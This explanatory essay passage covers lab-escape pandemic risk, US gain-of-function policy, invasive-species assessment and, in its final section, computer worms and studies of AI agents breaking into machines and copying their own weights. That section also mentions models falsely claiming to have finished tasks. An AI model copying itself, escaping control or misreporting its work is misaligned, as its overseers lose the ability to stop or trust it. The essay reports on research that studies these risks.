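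A good air filter is little help if people don't know they are handling a live virus, and such mistakes do happen. In 2005 laboratories in 18 countries accidentally received live H2N2 in sets of routine test samples, and health authorities had to ask them to destroy it. Dhawan and colleagues describe a 1995 epidemic of Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a disease that mosquitoes carry between horses and people. It caused at least 100,000 human cases and about 300 deaths. The virus matched a strain that a local laboratory used in its diagnostic materials, and earlier tests had found live virus in those materials. Many investigators suspect that it escaped by accident.

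Other estimates fall much closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's than to Fouchier's. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific put the chance that an accident in US research of this kind would cause a global pandemic at 0.002 to 0.1% a year. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* assumes that a quarter of such research takes place in the United States, so it puts the worldwide risk from accidents at 0.008 to 0.4% a year. It then doubles this to allow for deliberate misuse. According to *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, 14 laboratories were working by 2017 on dangerous bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals. If each carried the risk that Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated, the total would be 0.14 to 1.4% a year. The two ranges overlap, and the inputs are too uncertain to expect much closer agreement.

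Past safety records can do little to narrow the estimates of pandemic risk. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* notes that US laboratories reported 639 possible releases between 2004 and 2010. Eleven involved infected workers, none of whom died or infected anybody else. That is reassuring about ordinary laboratory work, but even if Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest estimate were right, a single laboratory would have about a 90% chance of operating for a hundred years without causing a pandemic.

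Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, therefore apply a test that does not require a precise probability. Under the Nuremberg Code, a statement of research ethics, an experiment that endangers life must offer benefits that are large enough to justify the risk and that safer methods could not provide. If scientists could learn as much from safer studies, it would not matter much whether the chance of a pandemic was one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand. Supporters of the research can still reply that safer studies would miss something important, but that disagreement is more about virology than about calculating the probability of a pandemic.

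### US policy in 2026

On July 20, 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) banned federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research. The ban covers research that could seriously harm society and that aims for, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes. One outcome is making a germ more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate. Others include making it more harmful, helping it resist treatment and recreating a germ that has died out, which apparently happened by accident in 1977. The policy's examples of serious harm include "the uncontrolled spread of a biological agent".

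Spread is therefore one concern among several, and a project to make a non-contagious germ deadlier could also lose its funding. The policy replaces one from 2024 and moves from listing germs to assessing what each experiment might produce. This makes sense for a hazard whose R can change with a few mutations, but it gives more discretion to whoever applies the rules.

Research that might produce one of the outcomes can still get federal money if an independent board finds that it does not meet the definition of dangerous research. The policy gave agencies 90 days to set up the board and 120 days, until mid-November, to issue guidance. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The ban generally does not cover purely computational work, including the design of new germs.

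The American Society for Microbiology objected that the categories are so broad that the ban could impede work on infectious diseases. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead. Even Lipsitch, who had long wanted stricter controls, was unsure what the policy would do. He said in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that agencies could implement it in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive".

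According to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes, projects that NIH had identified as potentially dangerous were still on hold in late November, awaiting the agency's own rules. The ban also covers only federal money. The government has asked a working group to consider rules for privately funded research, and says that stopping all potentially dangerous research in the United States would require new legislation. According to AIP's *Risky Research Review Act of 2025*, a Senate bill would create a separate Life Sciences Research Security Board. A committee advanced the bill in July 2025, but it had gone no further by May 2026.

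## How invasive-species assessment handles a hazard that people introduce

*A proposed unified framework for biological invasions* (Blackburn, Pyšek and colleagues, 2011) applies the term "biological invasion" only to species that human actions have moved beyond their natural range, not to species that arrive unaided. This distinction affects what officials do. *Structural and Conceptual Constraints Limiting Biological Invasion Management to Incremental Wins* (Haubrock, Everts and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a seed that reaches a new place on a person's boot. It would usually count as an introduction, and somebody might try to remove the plant. If the same seed arrived on a native migrating bird, officials would more likely treat it as a natural change and leave it alone.

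But the two seeds could grow into identical plants, and knowing about the boot doesn't help predict how far the plant will spread. Once a species has arrived, assessors mostly study the organism and the place it has reached. They call a species naturalised, or established, when it can sustain its own population in its new range "without direct intervention from humans", in the words of *Quantifying levels of biological invasion*. Such a species satisfies premise 2 in its weak sense, because somebody brought it in, but contradicts premise 3, because nobody has to keep it going.

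### Four stages and their barriers

Before 2011 most zoologists described an invasion as a series of stages, while most botanists described it as a series of barriers. Blackburn and colleagues combined the two descriptions and noted that different responses suit different stages. *A proposed unified framework to describe the management of biological invasions* later divided the responses more finely, into eight forms of management. Together they give roughly this picture:

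| Stage | Barriers | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | Geography, such as an ocean or a mountain range | Prevention: controlling trade routes and intercepting arrivals |
| Introduction | Captivity or cultivation | Prevention: limiting who may keep the species, and keeping it securely |
| Establishment | Survival and reproduction | Eradication |
| Spread | Dispersal, and unfamiliar environments | Containment, suppression and reducing the damage |

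Not every species meets every barrier. Ships carry thousands of marine animals around the world each hour in their ballast water, and these animals go straight into the sea on arrival without ever being kept in captivity.

The budgerigar, an Australian parrot, shows how differently one species can fare in different places. In Britain it is a common cage bird, and the few that escape soon die. On Tresco, one of the Isles of Scilly, a small free-flying colony survived and bred from 1972 to 1975, but it never became established because it apparently depended on people for extra food and shelter. In Florida budgerigars spread widely, then declined for unknown reasons. Blackburn and colleagues therefore classify each population separately, by how far its most advanced members have got in the invasion process.

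A population that spreads has to establish itself repeatedly, in places less and less like the first one. Even if one introduction fails, a later introduction of the same species to the same place may succeed, as happened with starlings in New York.

None of the stages measures harm. Blackburn and colleagues mention a single fox that reached Garden Island in Western Australia and had an impact there without founding a population. They also mention widespread species that reportedly do no harm, although they suspect there is too little evidence in most of these cases.

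Eradication is usually practical only while a species occupies a small area. Haubrock and colleagues describe Japanese knotweed, which can regrow from a piece of underground stem weighing a few grams. The stems can reach more than two metres down, so digging rarely gets them all, and disturbing them can spread the plant. Eradication has mostly succeeded in very small, isolated patches found early. Elsewhere, people have to keep suppressing the plant for years, and it commonly recovers when they stop. The harm from fraud, by contrast, ends if the people committing it stop.

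Economic studies generally find that preventing or containing an invasion is better value than repairing the damage later, according to *Invasive Insect Species*. Haubrock and colleagues agree that prevention is the best value where it is still possible, but suggest that it has become popular partly because managers have had little success with established species. They complain that few programmes compare their results with what would have happened if nobody had acted.

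### Why small introductions fail

Ecologists use the term propagule for anything that can start a new population, such as a seed, an egg or a group of animals. Low propagule pressure, meaning few or small introductions, is a common reason that introduced species fail to establish. A handful of animals may all be male, or a single bad winter may kill them. If they breed, they may suffer from inbreeding. Large or repeated introductions reduce these risks.

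In *The role of life history traits in mammalian invasion success*, Capellini, Baker and colleagues (2015) compared 518 mammal species, 172 of which people had introduced outside their native ranges. They counted a species as established only if at least one introduced population had lasted as long as the species' longest recorded lifespan, so a few ageing survivors would not normally qualify. Mammals that produced more young, and those that people had introduced to more places, were more likely to establish themselves and to spread.

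Productive mammals were also more likely to have been introduced. People had chosen species that were good at invading, mostly without meaning to. The share of introduced species that succeed is therefore a poor guide to a random species' chance of success.

Some small populations fail for a further reason. Their members may struggle to find mates, or may need a group to hunt or to notice predators, so each individual does worse when there are few others around. Ecologists call this an Allee effect. If it is strong enough, there is an Allee threshold, a population size below which the population shrinks and above which it grows. A simple model is

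growth rate = r × N × (N/A − 1) × (1 − N/K)

where N is the current population, A is the threshold, K is the largest population the habitat can support, and r is a positive number that sets the speed. Suppose that A is 50 and K is 1,000. At 40 animals the first bracket is −0.2 and the population shrinks. At 60 it is +0.2 and the population grows, until it approaches 1,000 and the second bracket falls to zero.

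In this model, 100 animals released together would found a population, but ten groups of 10 released in separate valleys would all die out. Without an Allee threshold, the separate groups might have a better chance of founding a population, since a local drought could not kill them all. Ecologists therefore consider the size of each introduction as well as the number of introductions. In practice, chance makes the threshold less sharp, because a hard winter could push a population of 60 below it.

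An Allee threshold makes eradication easier, since managers can leave the last few animals to die out. The most familiar cause of such a threshold is difficulty finding mates, which doesn't limit some invaders. A female marbled crayfish, for example, can carry hundreds of eggs and needs no male to fertilise them. According to Haubrock and colleagues, as trapping reduces a crayfish population, the remaining animals also become harder to catch, and each does better because it has fewer competitors.

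### The lag before spread

Many introduced species spread slowly for years after they arrive. Haubrock, Tarkan and colleagues (2025), in *The spread of non‐native species*, describe a typical invasion as a slow start called the lag phase, then rapid expansion, and finally a slowdown as the species fills the suitable habitat.

Some lags may just be the early part of ordinary growth. If ten insects arrive and their number doubles every year, there are only 320 after five years, which people may easily overlook, but more than 300,000 after fifteen. In other cases something has to change before growth can begin. For example, the population might cross its Allee threshold, adapt to its new surroundings or reach a better habitat.

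The brown alga *Rugulopteryx okamurae* arrived in the Thau Lagoon in France in 2002 and caused no visible trouble there for 13 years. In 2015 a further introduction brought it to the Strait of Gibraltar, where it spread rapidly and came to dominate reefs, with serious ecological and economic effects. The new location may have mattered more than the passage of time, but an assessment based on the species' first 13 years in Europe would have badly underestimated the harm it could do.

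### The tens rule

Most introductions fail. The best-known estimate is the tens rule, under which about one in ten introduced species becomes established and about one in ten of those becomes invasive. If the rule were right, an importer who brought in a hundred species could expect about one to become invasive.

*Resident Parasitoids and Biotic Resistance to Invasive Species in Hawaiʻi* reports that a later review by Jeschke and Pyšek found that the rule lacked empirical support, and that they proposed a figure of 25% for plants and invertebrates. If 25% applied at both steps, about one introduced species in sixteen would become invasive, instead of one in a hundred.

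The rule's proponents made an exception for insects and other organisms that people release to control weeds. According to *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, 61% of these became established, partly because people released them in large numbers.

The answer also depends on how long one waits. Schmidt and Drake (2011), in *Time since Introduction, Seed Mass, and Genome Size Predict Successful Invaders*, examined 7,866 ornamental plant species cultivated in Hawaii between 1840 and 1999. Only 5.3% had naturalised, below the one in ten that the rule predicts. But among the 815 species introduced more than 80 years earlier, 31% had naturalised, compared with about 2.4% of the rest. Some of this difference may be because the early settlers chose hardier plants or planted them more widely, but many of the recent arrivals may not have had time to naturalise.

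Missing records bias the figures the other way. *Diversity of introduced terrestrial flatworms in the Iberian Peninsula* notes that most failed introductions go unrecorded, as when a flatworm dies in a flowerpot. The success rate among known introductions will therefore tend to be higher than the true rate. Hawaii's ornamental plants are better evidence in this respect because gardeners and nurseries recorded what they grew.

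Most introduced species remain harmless, even on less optimistic figures. Of 26,242 alien plant species in Australia, *Quantifying levels of biological invasion* counts 2,739 as invasive and cites a prediction that a further 5,907 will become weeds. Even if all of those did, about two-thirds of the alien plants would cause little trouble. The practical problem is to identify the harmful species before they arrive.

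### Screening plants before import

Australia allows seeds to be imported only if their species is on a permitted list. The Department of Agriculture's *Weed Risk Assessment system* scores a plant proposed for import on up to 49 questions about its history, undesirable traits and biology. For example, assessors ask whether the plant has become a weed elsewhere, has thorns or burrs, is toxic to animals, has seeds that wind can carry, and can regrow from fragments.

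For a typical question, a yes adds a point, a no subtracts one and an unknown counts as zero. Some questions have other weights or assign points to answers differently. Australia accepts a plant with a total below 1 and rejects one with a total above 6. It also keeps out plants that score from 1 to 6 until further evaluation.

In a hypothetical assessment of a flowering shrub, each yes adds one point and each no subtracts one. The assessor answers yes to 14 questions and no to 9, and cannot answer the rest. The shrub scores 5, so it needs further evaluation. The unanswered questions include whether it has naturalised abroad and whether it is a garden weed there. If both answers turn out to be yes, the score rises to 7 and Australia rejects the shrub. If both are no, the score falls to 3 and the shrub still needs further evaluation.

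The developers of the Australian weed risk assessment system tested it on 370 species, ranging from serious weeds to useful plants, and set its thresholds to separate the weeds from the useful plants. Researchers have since tested it elsewhere, and *Consistent accuracy of the Australian weed risk assessment system across varied geographies* (Gordon, Onderdonk and colleagues, 2008) compared its results across six regions. *Accuracy and implications of implementing the Australian Weed Risk Assessment* (Gordon, 2008) reports that, on average, the system correctly rejected 90% of major invaders and correctly accepted 70% of harmless plants in such tests. It left 27% of species needing further evaluation, and a second set of questions reduced that share to 10%.

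Even with those accuracy rates, the system can produce many false alarms when invaders are rare. Suppose that importers propose 1,000 new plants, of which 10 would become major invaders, as the tens rule might suggest. If the system rejects 9 of those 10 and 10% of the harmless plants, it rejects 99 harmless plants, and only one rejected plant in twelve would have become a major invader. If 60 of the 1,000 were invaders, which is closer to the 25% rule, more than a third of the rejections would be correct. The share of correct rejections therefore depends heavily on the base rate, which nobody knows very well.

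The review *Weed risk assessment: a way forward or a waste of time?* concludes that such systems are usually not accurate enough, given how few plants become weeds, even after considering the gains and losses from each decision. However, a false alarm deprives gardeners of one new plant, while a missed invader may be impossible to remove. In the first calculation, the system turns away 11 harmless plants for every invader it stops. This is worthwhile if the average invader does more than 11 times as much damage as a harmless plant does good, which seems likely for a plant like knotweed and doubtful for a minor garden weed.

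The burden on importers may also be lighter than they fear. Gordon's team applied the system to 100 plants introduced to the United States since 1995. The system would have accepted over 70 and rejected fewer than 10, though the plants had arrived too recently for anyone to know whether those decisions were correct.

### The harlequin ladybird in Britain

The harlequin ladybird, *Harmonia axyridis*, is an Asian beetle that eats aphids, small insects that suck sap from crops. Growers in continental Europe introduced it to control aphids, mostly in glasshouses, from which some beetles may have escaped. *Ten years of invasion* (Roy and Brown, 2015) follows the beetle through all four of Blackburn's stages.

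People took the ladybird past the first barrier, the mountains that had blocked its natural spread from Asia. A population already invading eastern North America then seems to have been the source of the invasions in Europe, South America and Africa, which shows how one successful invasion can lead to others. In Europe, the invaders also seem to have interbred to some extent with the ladybirds that growers were using.

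Nobody deliberately released the harlequin ladybird in Britain. Some flew there from the continent, and others arrived accidentally with people or goods. The first record came from Sible Hedingham in Essex in 2004, though two sightings from 2003 came to light later. Britain's screening of species imported for pest control could not have stopped it, because nobody had applied to import it.

The harlequin ladybird survived its first recorded winter in Britain in 2004–2005 and has bred there since 2005, usually producing two generations a year. Native parasites rarely attack it. In one British study, parasites had infected 1.73% of harlequin pupae, compared with 20.91% of the pupae of the native seven-spot ladybird.

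By the end of 2004 there were about 100 verified British records of the beetle, mostly in the south-east. From 2004 to 2008 it advanced north by about 105 kilometres a year. By 2009 volunteers had recorded it in 1,022 squares, each 10 kilometres across, covering every region of England and Wales. Radar has detected harlequins and seven-spot ladybirds flying 1,100 metres above the ground at 60 kilometres an hour, for up to two hours.

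People also helped the beetle spread. The first harlequin recorded in Scotland, in 2007, had travelled in a suitcase, and others reached Northern Ireland and Orkney with vegetables. Ladybirds carried to a supermarket in Derby started a population that probably sped up the advance northwards. But none of these people wanted the beetle to spread, so their activity does not support premise 3, which is about effort towards the harm.

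Entomologists had predicted that the harlequin ladybird would cover the British mainland by 2008, but it remained scarce in Scotland, where it seldom bred. Cool, wet weather and upland habitats may both have limited its spread there.

Volunteers with the UK Ladybird Survey also recorded native species. Researchers assessed eight of these and found that seven had become less widespread, and that the declines correlated with the harlequin's arrival. Predation is a plausible cause, since harlequins eat other ladybirds in laboratory experiments, and researchers have found the DNA of two native species in the guts of wild harlequin larvae. But an American field study found no sign that harlequins ate other ladybirds' eggs, and suggested that competition might explain the declines there. There is fairly strong evidence that the harlequin harmed native ladybirds, but weaker evidence of how it did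 so.

The harlequin still eats aphids, and was the most common aphid predator in one study of English bean fields. Nobody had measured its overall benefit to British crops. It also gathers in houses for the winter, where it stains furniture and smells unpleasant, but Roy and Brown consider this a minor nuisance for most people.

By the time the harlequin ladybird's effects were clear, it was too late to eradicate it. Traps baited with the scent that harlequins use to gather might protect a vineyard, but a national network would need too many of them. A parasitic mite can make female harlequins sterile, but releasing it would mean introducing one organism to control another, which is how the harlequin problem began. The mite also attacks some native ladybirds, and Roy and Brown think releasing it would be too risky.

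### Disagreements about spread, harm and prediction

The harlequin is easy to classify because it crossed a country in a few years, but slower invasions are harder. Haubrock, Tarkan and colleagues note that "spread" has no widely accepted threshold, so researchers tend to record only whether a species is spreading, not how fast. The speed can vary widely even within a species. House sparrows advanced between 6 and over 100 kilometres a year in different parts of Australia.

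Capellini and colleagues counted a mammal as successful at spreading if one of its populations showed "a remarkable range expansion", which leaves room for judgement. *Invasion strategies in round goby (Neogobius melanostomus)* adds that the lag phase makes it hard to tell from field data whether a population is still establishing itself or has begun to spread. A different cutoff would change how many species count as invasive, and so would change any rule based on that count, such as the tens rule.

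People also disagree about whether an invasive species must cause harm, and about what counts as harm. In *Invasion triangle* (Perkins, Leger and Nowak, 2011), a species is invasive only if it spreads and has negative effects on the species already there. Blackburn and colleagues leave harm out of their definition, so they would count a plant that covers a continent without hurting anything as invasive. Whether an effect is negative can depend on who is judging. A farmer may welcome a ladybird that eats aphids, while a conservationist regrets the native ladybirds it displaces.

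Whether a species is considered native can matter a great deal in such disputes. Spain spends a lot of money protecting the Italian crayfish, although historical documents suggest that King Philip II introduced it in the 16th century. Some geneticists and officials reject that account. In their 2026 review, Haubrock and colleagues object that once people treat a species as native, they stop weighing the money spent on it against other conservation needs, though the review does not recommend eradicating the crayfish. Haubrock and colleagues think most conflicts over managing alien species are about competing aims, such as protecting ecosystems and sparing animals from suffering, and that more science alone would not resolve them.

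Predicting which species will invade is a difficult scientific problem. Perkins and colleagues report that traits consistently linked to invasion have proved hard to find, although researchers once hoped to identify invaders by traits such as fast growth or early reproduction. A more recent attempt, *Trait-based prediction of disease-vector mosquito invasion potential*, lists 15 mosquito species that its models missed on at least one measure. One is *Anopheles darlingi*, which carries malaria. The model gave it about an 8% probability of establishing itself outside its native range, although confirmed records show that it had done so.

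A record of invasion elsewhere is often the best clue to whether a species will invade, but a species that nobody has moved before has no such record. *How robust is the Australian Weed Risk Assessment protocol?* (2012) reports a test of the protocol on 115 pine species, using their history in New Zealand and Great Britain. The protocol's scores could distinguish pines that naturalised from those that did not, but only with information about how the trees had behaved in other countries. Even with that information, the scores did not predict which naturalised pines would spread.

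## Software that copies itself, from computer worms to AI models

Software can spread without any plan, as influenza and knotweed do. Computer worms have done so since the 1980s. They have no judgement, and some have spread much further than the people who released them wanted.

### Three worms

On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet. According to the appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991, Morris wanted it to spread widely without drawing attention or taking up much of any computer's time. The worm checked whether a computer already had a copy and normally moved on if it did. But Morris worried that programmers would protect their machines by making them falsely report a copy, so he made the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported having one.

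He had badly underestimated how often copies would come back to the same machine. A computer that had answered yes 70 times would have ten extra copies, and computers around the United States slowed to a halt or crashed. A common estimate, little more than a guess, is that the worm reached about 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet at the time. When Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Under Premise 3, harm stops when the human effort behind it stops. But the worm kept causing harm while Morris, the one person responsible, was trying to end it, and the harm continued until other programmers had cleaned up the machines.

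Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, soon infected millions of Windows computers. Its operators could send orders to those computers through a changing list of website addresses. In early 2009 a coalition of technology companies and researchers began to register or block the addresses, and the operators lost most of their control, but the worm kept copying itself. Microsoft still found it on about 1.7 million computers in late 2011. Later estimates were about 400,000 in 2015 and 500,000 in 2019. (These estimates are too rough to show that it had started growing again.)

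A worm without operators usually does less damage than one that criminals are using. Criminals could no longer tell most of the machines infected with Conficker to send spam or steal passwords, though organisations still had to pay to remove the worm. But it declined surprisingly slowly. The imprisoned hacker's script, which started with 1,000 stolen logins and lost a tenth of them each day, would have about two left after two months. Conficker was still around after ten years because it kept infecting new machines, which replaced some of those it lost.

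Russian military intelligence released NotPetya as a weapon against Ukraine in June 2017, according to the American and British governments. It looked like ransomware, which locks up files until the victim pays, but it destroyed data whether or not anyone paid. It quickly spread beyond Ukraine to companies such as the Danish shipping firm Maersk and the American drug maker Merck. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) puts the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion. NotPetya's makers may not have cared about victims abroad, but it also hit the Russian oil company Rosneft, which they are very unlikely to have intended.

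All three worms belong in the top right cell of the table of four combinations, which holds hazards that copy themselves but take no harmful steps of their own choosing. NotPetya and Conficker clearly belong there because their creators wrote them to do what they did. Morris's worm is less obvious because nobody wanted the crashes. But it only followed the rule Morris had written about every seventh yes, so it was closer to the van whose brakes fail than to the courier who chooses to drive on the pavement.

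### What AI could add to a worm

An ordinary worm can enter only machines with the particular flaws its author knew about. Guan and colleagues point out that patching those flaws has so far been enough to interrupt a worm's spread. Months before the NotPetya attack, Microsoft had issued a patch for one of the flaws the attack used, but many victims had not installed it. A worm containing an AI model might be able to examine an unfamiliar machine and find another way in, so one patch would no longer stop it.

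AI models are harder to spread than worms because they are much larger. NotPetya was well under a megabyte, while one of the models that Palisade Research had agents copy in its tests has about 119 gigabytes of weights, more than 100,000 times as much data. That model also needs graphics processors (GPUs), the expensive chips on which most large AI models run. An AI model can therefore spread to far fewer computers than a worm can, and each copy takes longer.

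Discussions of self-copying AI often treat very different achievements as if they were the same. It helps to separate four levels:

| Level | What a system has to do |
|---|---|
| Parts of the task | Complete some of the jobs that copying requires, each tested separately |
| The full cycle | Make a working copy that can repeat the process, in a setting that researchers have prepared |
| Persistence | Keep copies running while people try to find and remove them |
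| Growth in the wild | Increase in number on machines that nobody prepared for it |

The worms show that these levels do not measure intelligence. Morris's program spread across the internet within hours, and Conficker survived for years against a well-organised defence. AI models have so far been much worse than worms at spreading and surviving, though much more impressive in other respects.

### Parts of the task

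AISI's *RepliBench*, released in 2025, separately tested four abilities that an AI agent would need to spread across the internet: obtaining a model's weights, installing itself on new machines, getting money or computing power, and keeping its access without coming back under human control. Its 20 families of tasks used simulated versions of outside services, such as banks and cloud companies, where possible.

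The best model had better than even odds of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 task families, and on nine of the 20 in their hardest form. A model that succeeds on only 7% of tries has about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Allowing ten tries is a sensible way to look for early signs of danger, since a real agent might also get to try again, but the results don't show that the model could do most of these tasks reliably.

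AI models in early 2025 were good at renting computers and handling cryptocurrency. They failed completely at a simulated identity check like those banks use, and they struggled to set up copies that would keep running. In their research paper, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues concluded that these models posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly. Some models claimed to have finished tasks they had not started, or skipped parts that seemed unethical, so the test scores may understate what they could do.

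RepliBench separately tests the tasks a model would need to do to spread by itself. A model that can't do one of them probably can't spread, but one that can do them all separately may still fail to do them in a row. Later studies tested the whole sequence, so RepliBench is now mainly of historical interest.

### The Fudan study

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 AI systems at Fudan University in Shanghai for *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They told each system to copy itself to another device it could access, without telling it how. A trial counted as a success if the copy ran separately and responded to requests. Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten trials.

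The smallest successful model had about 14 billion parameters (weights) and could run on a personal computer. Success rose from 10% at that size to 70% for a model with 123 billion parameters, but ten trials are too few to estimate each model's success rate precisely. A system with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten trials about 35% of the time, so some of the 21 systems that never succeeded may have had the ability. The forum post *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* had already found statistical gaps in an earlier paper by the Fudan group, which reported success rates of 50% and 90% for two models.

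The setting was also easy. The agents had permission to use the destination, so they did not have to break into anything, and the "device" was a separate environment on a server the researchers controlled. Each copy had everything it would need to copy itself again, so in that sense the study reached the full cycle. But it is closer to showing that a model can install software than that it could spread where people don't want it. Installing a working copy of a large AI model is still a long job with many chances to go wrong. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested some of their own models in 2024 and early 2025 and reported that those models could complete only a few of the main steps.

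### Copies that break in

Palisade Research added the break-in. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, agents received one written instruction to enter a server and install a working AI model on it, and then worked without human help. Across the whole project Palisade ran more than 1,000 experiments. The best-known result is the rise from 6% to 81% between two of Anthropic's models, which came out only nine months apart:

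| Model | Released | Runs without a refusal | Broke in | Transferred the weights | Left a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |

Even the oldest of these models broke in every time, but the newer ones were better at moving an enormous set of files to another machine and making it work there. The share of runs in which OpenAI's models left a working copy rose from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4, excluding runs in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, so it left a working copy in about 15% of all its attempts.

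Palisade had Claude and the GPT models install copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rather than copies of themselves, because their own weights stay on their developers' computers. An outbreak that Opus 4.6 started this way would therefore continue at Qwen's success rate, not Opus's 81%. Palisade uses the 81% figure to estimate what open-weight models might achieve once they catch up, which is reasonable but still a forecast.

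Open-weight models copied their own weights, but less reliably. Among runs in which the model did not refuse, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9 of 47 (19%) and the smaller, newer Qwen3.6-27B in 16 of 48 (33%). When copies of the larger model went on to attack further machines, the success rate was 9% for the next machine and 6% for the one after that. If each stage allowed only one attempt, all three would succeed about once in a thousand times. An agent in the real world could try again or try many machines.

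In one demonstration, Palisade started Qwen3.6-27B on a computer in Canada with a single instruction. The model, and then its copies, broke into machines in the United States, Finland and India, exploiting a different flaw in each. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was still working when Palisade ended the test. This was a full cycle of self-replication, even under Palisade's strict condition that copies must be able to repeat the process. The demonstration shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed.

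Palisade acknowledges that the setting made the task much easier. Each target had one simple flaw and none of a company's usual defences, and it stored login details where few real websites would. The instruction also named the target. Outside the test, an agent would have to find vulnerable machines with suitable GPUs, which Palisade thinks is probably the main obstacle.

Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes two outside experts who thought the self-replicating AI in the study was less dramatic than it sounded. Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School called it "more a worm with a planner attached". Jeff Watkins, of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, argued that moving the data needed to copy a model around a monitored network would look suspicious, and that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos needs too much hardware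 to feasibly copy itself. Watkins was more worried about criminals using AI agents to speed up familiar attacks.

The point about hardware is strong for the largest models. The comparison with a worm is less reassuring than it may sound, because worms are the standard example of software that keeps spreading after its author has stopped. Watkins's main worry is consistent with Palisade's results, since a criminal could deliberately start a self-copying agent. Palisade discusses that danger before the danger of an AI that decides to copy itself.

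### A week in a simulated company

In June 2026, Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, built a worm around an open-weight model small enough to run on one GPU. They released it in an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices, each with a weakness common in real companies. They repeated the experiment 15 times and let the worm run for seven days each time.

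On average, the worm gained full control of 23.1 machines and installed itself on 20.4 of them, or about 62% of the network. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations. When the worm captured a machine with a GPU, it put a new copy of the model there. Worm copies on weaker devices then sent their queries to that machine, so the worm got its computing power from captured machines and did not depend on any AI company. It also exploited three security flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended.

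These results are the strongest so far for the full cycle, because the worm kept choosing targets and spreading for a week instead of following a short chain. Guan and colleagues' worm also tailored its attacks cheaply, without its operator paying for computing power or expertise. A human expert can tailor an attack to one company but needs time and money for each new victim, while an ordinary worm is cheap but inflexible.

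Even so, the researchers had put a weakness on every machine. They had also written elaborate software around the model to make up for what a small model forgets or doesn't know, so the result is weaker evidence of what such a model could do with ordinary tools. They deliberately left out anything that would help the worm hide. That was responsible, but it means the experiment tested the worm's ability to spread much more than its ability to survive once somebody starts looking for it.

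### Small models on cheap devices

Both studies needed machines with GPUs. Zhou and Freeman (2026), researchers at Anthropic, examined whether an AI model could copy itself without GPUs. They published three experiments on October 12, 2026, in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, and concluded that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across devices such as smart ovens and television boxes.

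*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the researchers began by testing hardware. They split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android television boxes, each of which cost about $55 and had too little memory to hold the model alone. The model ran at 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a 300-token paragraph would take about 13 minutes. If setting up another copy took 100,000 tokens, the boxes would need about three days, which is consistent with the researchers' expectation that the number of copies would double only every few days.

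In another experiment, a model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of nine kinds of hardware. Small models also did better when they could read notes from earlier attempts. Nolan reports that success at this kind of set-up rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Nobody retrained the model between generations, so a population of copies might become better at spreading just by keeping records. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report, letting the small model consult the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did not help, because the small model could not produce useful questions.

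The experiment that attracted the most attention used eight cloud computers behind a firewall, each imitating an Android device. The researchers put a worm on one of them, with instructions to find the others, copy itself and set up a working AI model on each. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and, according to the Chinese report, seven in the fifth. Smaller models could do many of the steps but could not carry them out in sequence.

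Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". According to Nolan, he pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents had instructions to spread, and that the devices required no login. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) adds that the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and The Register's Brandon Vigliarolo raised similar objections. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, saw the study more favourably, as a reminder to watch for when such abilities arrive.

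A further weakness is that GLM-5.2 stayed on a separate server and directed the copying from there, because the imitation devices were too small to run it. On each device it installed a model with 8 billion parameters, which could not have directed the next step by itself. Switching off the server would have stopped the whole outbreak. The kind of replicator Zhou and Freeman warn about would have no such central point, which is why they expect it to be hard to shut down.

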